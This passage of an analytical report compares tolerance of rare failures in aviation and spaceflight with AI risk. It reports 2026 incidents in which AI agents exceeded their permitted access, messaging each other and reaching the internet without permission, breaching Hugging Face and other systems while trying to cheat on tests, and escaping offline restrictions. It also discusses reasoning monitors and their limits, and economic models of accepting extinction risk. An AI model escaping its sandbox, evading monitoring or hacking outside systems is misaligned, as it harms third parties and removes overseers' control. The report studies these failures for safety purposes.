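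On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and rubber seals work less well in the cold. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The launch had already been postponed several times. Barkett and colleagues say that pressure to launch had gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that people urging delay had to show that the launch was unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven astronauts.

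Shuttles had made 24 flights by then, and seven had come back with heat damage to the O-rings between booster segments. Those seven safe returns are weak evidence that such damage was tolerable, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they rule out only a chance of disaster above about 35 per cent per damaged flight (0.65^7 is about 0.05).

The pattern of damage was better evidence than the safe returns. During the argument over the launch, people compared only the flights that had damage, and saw that it had occurred on both warm and cold days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 launches with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer had damage, but all four colder launches did, and none of those four was below 53°F (12°C).

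The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the shuttle. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Twenty-four flights without the loss of a shuttle could hardly settle this disagreement. The chance of such a run was about 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were, so it favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.3. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000.

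Feynman also objected to how some NASA officials described the damage. They spoke of a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring. But a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam doesn't show that the beam is three times as strong as it needs to be, because the beam should not crack at all.

NASA redesigned the joints, and no other shuttle was lost to a joint failure. But in 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and fatally damaged its wing. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which they had pictures, and that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA had repaired the fault that destroyed Challenger but had continued to accept recurring faults as routine. In all, it lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers'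 estimate.

### How people judge a near miss

In one experiment from *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, had participants, including NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who cut corners to save time. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a serious problem and escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

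In a second experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm, with a 40 per cent chance that a severe storm would wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figure for the danger. A rover with a 40 per cent chance of failure in each storm would still survive three storms about one time in five.

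The participants might reasonably have doubted the 40 per cent figure after several safe drives. But Dillon and Tinsley argue that those drives mostly changed how dangerous the storm felt, not the probability people gave it. The exercises were also short, and nobody's job or life was at stake, so they can't show how often real engineers make the mistake.

A near miss can make people more careful if they see how close it came to disaster. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks when a near miss looked like a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when it looked like one that almost did. So whether people learn from a near miss depends partly on who describes it and how.

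### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has better procedures for learning from failures than almost any other industry, but they did not prevent the second crash of a 737 MAX. Boeing developed the aircraft in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It modified an old design so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. During development, engineers gave the software more power to push the nose down and let it rely on one sensor. Someone assessed each change and found it acceptable.

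According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also told regulators that a 737 MAX system's good record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence of its safety. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody had told the pilots about the differences. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the FAA. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing where it should have checked.

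A Lion Air 737 MAX had a near miss on 28 October 2018, when a faulty sensor made the software push its nose down again and again. With help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. The crew's written report left out the most alarming symptoms and what they had done to regain control. Mechanics dealt with the problems that the report did mention and cleared the aircraft to fly. It crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing 189 people.

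Within ten days of the first 737 MAX crash, the US regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In November 2018 American Airlines pilots met Boeing and pressed it to act faster. An executive replied that the company did not want to rush the repair and get it wrong. In December the regulator's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

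The executive had a point, because a hasty change to flight software can introduce a new fault. But the aircraft could have stayed on the ground in the meantime. That would have been very expensive, since airlines depended on the 737 MAX and had ordered thousands more. It is hard to prove how much this influenced the regulator, which may have believed that pilots could now cope. Still, the claim that accidents lead to repair depends on a useful product attracting money and attention when it fails, and here the product's usefulness also made it expensive to ground.

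Boeing eventually repaired the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software now compares two sensors, and pilots can overpower it. The grounding lasted 20 months and began only after 346 people had died.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Their research led to high reliability theory, the main rival to Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

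Researchers have studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets about a minute apart on a short deck crowded with fuel, bombs and people. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and much of the crew leaves every year. In calm periods the officers give orders in the usual way, but when the pace rises, whoever knows most about a problem takes charge of it. Anyone on deck can stop a landing, whatever their rank. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman once reported that he had lost a tool, which a jet engine might have sucked in. Commanders sent airborne planes to land ashore while the crew searched the deck. The next day they praised the seaman at a ceremony.

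Air traffic control avoids Dillon and Tinsley's problem by counting any breach of its spacing rules as an error, however far the aircraft were from colliding. Controllers must keep aircraft cruising at the same altitude about five nautical miles apart. Since the 1980s, computers in American control centres have recorded breaches automatically, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether an uneventful flight was a success or a lucky escape.

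La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, describe organisations that can't afford to learn mainly by trial and error, because a single error may cost more than the lesson is worth. They and their colleagues name several conditions that seem to keep such organisations reliable:

- Leaders value safety as highly as output and pay for it, and outsiders watch closely to see that they do.
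- Several people or systems check the same operation.
- Crews train constantly, including for emergencies that have never happened.
- People who report their own mistakes receive thanks.
- Operators understand the technology almost completely.

One weakness of the theory is that the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Others may have had the same habits and failed. Vaughan's account of Challenger has the opposite problem. It starts from a disaster, so we can't learn from it how many organisations drifted for a while and then corrected themselves. The carriers also acquired their skill only after heavy losses. Accidents destroyed 776 American naval aircraft in 1954 alone.

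The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The commands that handled the weapons had ample money, strict discipline and many backups, but Sagan found a series of near accidents during the Cold War. Officers had hidden or played down some of them because they feared blame. The conditions La Porte and colleagues describe probably help, but an organisation can appear to meet them when it does not.

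### AI agents that left their tests

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also had warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May, agents in training began to leave one another messages and reach the internet, both without OpenAI's permission. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know that the agents could exchange messages.

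In early July the agents overloaded a shared internal service and it went down. Like the Lion Air mechanics, security staff repaired only the weaknesses they knew about. They rebuilt the service and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

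The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

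Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that, after OpenAI's disclosure, it had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left it open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

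In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had already described milder forms of both behaviours in its published reports on earlier models, but its pre-release tests had not indicated anything this severe.

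Meta and Google confirmed breaches too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and the Indian Express reported in a September headline that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

Companies often learned of these events late, and sometimes waited before telling anyone:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
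| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 2026 | 19–20 July | Intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| OpenAI model enters Australian government websites | June 2026 | August | September |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August | September |

In the Australian case, the model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

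### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. The first pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early signs that the company's coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

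OpenAI also extended its monitoring to many more tests and training runs. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals, so monitors that rely on it can miss problems.

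On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be working offline got around its restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help with its task. An automatic shutdown should have stopped it but failed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, past the 30-minute limit in the August rules. OpenAI then paused training, testing and all tool use for its most capable models.

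OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time with no live internet access. Since July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as recording results. It set other AI agents to attack these connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

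Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of a breach, and later paused its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and stricter rules for the outside companies that run tests. The company had also acted on some earlier warnings. In February it threw away three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty.

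### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues wrote after the Hugging Face attack, and argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA and Boeing did. They name four causes:

- Competition makes delay expensive.
- Each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve.
- Warnings get lost between teams.
- The companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules.

The events of 2026 support much of this. OpenAI's warning from late May did not reach the people who needed it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, a small example of normalization. Disclosure has also been patchy. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a disused German wiki but chose not to disclose it, on the grounds that it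 was not a security incident. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

But a drifting organisation and a learning one can look alike, because both have incidents and both revise their rules. Barkett and colleagues admit this and suggest a way to tell them apart. They expect a learning company to change its rules when it discovers something about safety, and a drifting one to loosen them when competition increases.

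By that test, the changes since July look mostly like learning. They followed incidents, made the rules stricter, and delayed valuable work. The September pause is the best evidence, because OpenAI stopped after an escape in which the agent had done no known damage beyond sending a chatbot some questions. NASA, by contrast, accepted damaged O-rings because the shuttle had returned safely. It helped that OpenAI had written down its assumptions beforehand. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so reaching it was a failure even if no harm followed, just as flying two aircraft too close together is an error even if they don't collide.

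Other evidence points towards drift. OpenAI's option to adjust its requirements after a competitor's risky release is the kind of rule that Barkett and colleagues would expect to spread. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company also says that its pause hurt it competitively and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Any organisation is also at its most careful a few months after a public scandal, as NASA was careful after Challenger.

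AI companies meet only some of the conditions for high reliability. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, and independent researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. But outsiders need the companies' permission to investigate, and nobody understands the models nearly as well as sailors understand a flight deck. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its worst incident. When it simulated the situation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

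That is an improvement, but it is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Boeing could test its repaired software with a false sensor reading because the software could not recognise a test. But Anthropic's models can sometimes recognise one, and Anthropic cannot give them a real company to attack to find out whether they would stop in the real world.

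## How much risk of catastrophe a large benefit could justify

Sam Altman refused a 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity, but left open whether he would accept 1 per cent. If large benefits can justify some risk of extinction, there should be a highest risk worth taking, and economists have tried to calculate it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University imagines an AI that makes everyone much richer but might kill them all, and asks how long people should run it.

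### Trading growth against survival

In Jones's model, running the AI for T years raises each person's yearly consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, from c₀ to

c = c₀e^(gT)

where g is the growth rate. If g is 10 per cent, ten years of AI make people about 2.7 times as rich. The chance that humanity survives is

S = e^(−δT)

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If δ is 1 per cent, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the ten years. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then stay at the new level of consumption for ever.

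One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, but carries a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs to know what life is worth in terms of consumption. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Jones calls this ratio v. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v, so people should stop when

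v = g / δ

With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, g/δ is 10. This is higher than v, which starts at 6, so people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they would pay more for an extra year of life, so v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so they should never start. At this growth rate, they should start only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 per cent.

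How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion, or γ (gamma). When γ is 1, which they call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. For 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, Jones finds:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
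|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Charles Jones's paper "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" models the trade-off between faster economic growth from AI and the risk that AI ends humanity. One example assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. In that example, the best choice is to accept a one in three chance of ending humanity for a two in three chance of making everyone 55 times richer.

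The logarithmic case becomes stranger if AI is safer. With a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the same formula implies that people would run the AI for 140 years, until they were 1.2 million times richer, and accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction along the way. It is hard to believe that people a million times richer than we are would keep gambling their lives for more. This seems a good reason to doubt logarithmic utility for gambles of this size.

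### The ceiling on what wealth can add

When γ is 2, the formula for how good life is at consumption c, taking today's average as 1 and death as worth 0, is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Life today scores 6. Doubling wealth raises the score to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises the score to 6.9, and no amount of wealth raises it above 7. So even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth. If the alternative were to stay at today's level forever, a 1 in 7 chance of extinction would cancel out that gain.

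In a second model, Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive because people will become rich anyway. All the danger comes at the moment they adopt the AI. He calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
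| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, greater wealth soon stops justifying more risk, whereas under Starr's rule it keeps justifying more. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty, a result Jones finds unappealing.

### Longer lives

The last column of the table covers the case where AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and so raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, since a person with plenty of possessions can still want more years to enjoy them.

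Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, in addition to the chance of dying. At today's death rate of 1 per cent a year, a person's future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. Someone who gained no wealth could therefore accept a 1 in 4 chance of death in exchange for the lower death rate, because three quarters of 67 is about 50.

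The strongest form of the weighing claim is that a large enough benefit could justify a risk of catastrophe. AI companies come close to this claim when they talk about curing most diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops it further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only existing people count. For example, if AI would give a person 400 more years instead of 40, she could accept a 90 per cent chance of immediate death and still expect as many years on average.

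But a patient might refuse surgery this year if a safer operation were coming soon. In his comparison, Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI, although medicine has long been lowering it. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of his work, allows for growth without AI and for a pause to work on safety, and shows that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

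Jones also counts only each person's chance of dying, so by his standard the hypothetical technologies A and B are equally bad. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that taking their view would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, the country's total yearly output, to limit its spread. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spreading that amount over 20 years would justify spending about 5 per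 cent of GDP a year.

That assumes the money would remove the whole risk. In the paper's main example, the chance of extinction within about a decade is 1 per cent, and at most half of that risk is preventable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. Jones calculates that the best policy would be to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

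These figures look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The model appears to measure the value of a life in single years of consumption but the cost in ten-year periods, which would overstate the benefit about tenfold.

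After that correction, a purely selfish person would spend nothing in the main example. Spending 1 per cent of one year's GDP would cost each person $850 and reduce their risk by an amount worth about $350. The spending would be worthwhile if the risk were above roughly 2.5 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so his conclusion that the world spends too little may still be right. His guess about what the money could achieve may also be too low for the first, cheapest safety measures.

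Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without counting the value of future generations.

### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

A government could introduce AI in a few industries and watch for trouble, rather than adopting it everywhere or rejecting it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that may turn out to have very harmful uses after some industries have become unable to give it up. Schools, for example, might find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to get rid of them.

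In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to 3 per cent after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and then in the others as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

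If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a few years' delay loses only a small share of benefits that will grow quickly for a long time. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

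Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. This assumption fits dangers that researchers can discover in a laboratory. They acknowledge that if faults appear only in use, some early use is worthwhile as an experiment. The disaster in the model also leaves people alive to stop adopting the technology, so the model is a better guide to mass unemployment or cyberattacks than to extinction.

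In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. The externalities Garfinkel describes lead users to take too much risk for the same reason. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology according to the expected harm to others, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster seems unlikely.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

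In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis could break down when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome might be. Using global warming as his example, he assumed a 5 per cent chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, with a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He called the estimates extremely crude, but past data can't rule out such warming because no one has any experience of a world that hot.

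A range of possible outcomes has a fat tail if worse outcomes become less likely only slowly. Suppose γ is 2, so that each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss of welfare about ten times as large. If each further tenfold fall is 20 times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that a similar problem can arise when people must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary.

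An economist can avoid an infinite answer by setting a limit on the worst loss, as Weitzman does. He bases the limit on something like the value of a life, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. The analysis must include losses of up to 99 per cent of consumption if the value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and up to 99.9 per cent if it is 1,000 times.

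William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is far smaller than 1 in a trillion. He thinks a realistic theory would let them tolerate a tiny risk that is ruinously expensive to remove. He also found that deep falls in output were fairly common in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, but that the deepest were too rare for the theorem to apply unless people are unusually averse to risk.

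Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He said he cared more about the basic idea than the mathematics, and pointed out that Nordhaus's own results depended on the questionable assumption that a curve designed for mild warming could be extended to estimate the damage from extreme heat.

Nordhaus seems right that the loss doesn't have to be infinite. Jones's model treats extinction as a very large but finite loss, which avoids the difficulty in Taleb's argument about ruin. But Nordhaus's data on countries offer little reassurance about AI, since even the worst-hit country could trade with the rest of the world and ask it for help. Nordhaus agrees that unlikely disasters need careful attention, and his examples include "robotic enslavement".

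Weitzman's warning matters even when the loss is finite. Suppose an adviser is 90 per cent sure that an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 20 per cent. Her overall estimate is about 2.1 per cent, which is above Jones's limit of 1.9 per cent when γ is 3. She should therefore advise against the system, even though she thinks the risk is probably only 0.1 per cent.

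### One decision for everyone

Jones's calculations assume a single planner who chooses for the whole population, but real people would disagree about how much risk to accept. When γ is 2, someone with half the average consumption should be willing to start the AI at a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent, because extra consumption is worth so much to them. Someone with twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8 per cent. Old people might accept a larger risk than young people for a cure for ageing, since they have fewer years to lose. Whoever starts the AI takes the risk on everyone's behalf, whereas Bostrom's surgical patient can decide for himself.

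The planner also gives everyone the same rate of growth. If most of the gains from AI went to the owners of a few companies, other people would bear the same risk of extinction for much less benefit. And the companies choose how much risk to take, though most of the harm would fall on others. In slides from July 2025, Jones asks how to make AI laboratories take this harm into account, and leaves open how competition between them affects the decision.

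### How much future people count

Suppose AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, and γ is 2. When Jones reduces the discount on the future from 1 per cent a year to slightly below zero, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the weight on later generations grows further, because people would be risking an endless future only to become rich sooner.

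But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because every later generation also lives longer. With a constant birth rate, the lower death rate also makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on this growth. If the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

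So caring about future people doesn't always favour caution. But the 91 per cent figure depends on the assumption that humanity can get longer lives only by taking this gamble now. If people could get them safely a century later, waiting would mean losing one century of benefits out of a very long future, so anyone who cared greatly about that future would wait.

Shulman and Thornley have a different objection to appealing to the interests of future people. Taken literally, the argument would require reducing the risk of extinction even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. They don't think democratic governments can base their policies on such an argument.

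### Taking the risk later

Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until AI is safer, but he leaves this choice out of his calculations. His second model can give a rough idea of what waiting is worth. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10 per cent growth but would not lengthen lives, and using it today carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Using it today is just worth the risk, since the highest risk worth taking under these assumptions is 4.9 per cent. But waiting ten years would be better if safety research could bring the risk below about 2.9 per cent by then.

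Waiting does far more harm if AI would halve the death rate, because people go on dying at the old rate in the meantime. Even removing the 4 per cent risk entirely would then justify a delay of only about six and a half years. This is why Bostrom, who counts only people alive now, often favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He cautions in the online version of his paper that he has set aside the aim of minimising the risk of extinction, and that considering it could change the best date.

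Waiting can also be dangerous. Jones notes that the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell think humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to endanger itself but too poor to spend enough on protection. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. That argument works only if people use their new wealth to become safer and the technology that makes them rich doesn't create a greater danger first.

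### Where the figure for the risk comes from

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer depends on the risk. With logarithmic utility, the answer is forty years of AI at 1 per cent and none at 2 per cent. Surviving for a few years would provide little evidence about which figure was right.

The size of the benefits doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. If AI raised growth to 20 per cent instead of 10, the highest yearly risk at which it is worth starting would double, from about 1.7 per cent to 3.3 per cent, but the AI would be no less dangerous. Jones suspects that the AI capable of transforming living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity. If so, evidence of enormous benefits might be a reason to raise the estimate of the risk.

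## Which AI failures resemble air crashes, and which do not

AI failures range from giving a wrong answer about cough medicine to helping someone start an epidemic, so a single estimate of the risk from "AI" can't show whether people should treat it like aviation. Anyone comparing the two has to consider each kind of failure separately.

Aviation's history suggests seven conditions under which it is reasonable to tolerate rare failures:

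- The worst loss is bounded. Somebody has to be left to repair the fault and enjoy the benefits.
- Failures are mostly independent. Otherwise a fault that seems rare can strike everywhere at once.
- People notice failures and trace their causes. Nobody can repair a fault that nobody has found.
- Repair outpaces recurrence. Knowing the cause is little help if the failure keeps spreading faster than people can fix it.
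- The system stays similar enough to learn from. A lesson from one version is useful only if it still applies to the next.
- The people at risk share the benefit and can refuse it. Otherwise one group is gambling with another group's lives.
- People can withdraw the system. If a repair fails or takes too long, stopping is the only protection left.

AI failures resemble air crashes to varying degrees, and some differences matter more than others. If a spelling checker gets the same word wrong for a billion people, its failures are not independent, but hardly anyone is worse off.

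A technology that fails some of the conditions may still be safe if its failures are extremely unlikely. But then somebody has to show that they are unlikely, and can't just point out that people put up with air crashes.

The table gives rough judgements. "If hosted" means that the answer is yes only while the developer runs the model on its own servers.

| Condition | Air crash | Robotaxi crash | Bad chatbot advice | AI-assisted cyberattack | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control |
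|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss is bounded | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Disputed | Disputed |
| Failures are independent | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| People notice and trace them | Yes | Yes | Often not | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
| Repair outpaces recurrence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| System stays similar | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
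| Those at risk benefit and can refuse | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| People can withdraw it | Yes | Yes | If hosted | Often not | If hosted | Disputed |

### Robotaxis and chatbots

Robotaxi crashes are the AI failures most like air crashes. They rarely kill more than a few people, the car's own cameras record them, and regulators can take the cars off the road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors, the company's main owner, gave up the robotaxi business the following year. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that losing its permits was a major reason Cruise fell behind the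 more cautious Waymo.

Robotaxis meet two of the conditions less well. All of a company's cars run much the same software, so they can fail together. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped in the streets at the same time. Stopped cars are mostly a nuisance, but a bad update or a hacker could make a whole fleet dangerous. Pedestrians also can't refuse to share the road with robotaxis, although Waymo's injury figures suggest that robotaxis benefit them.

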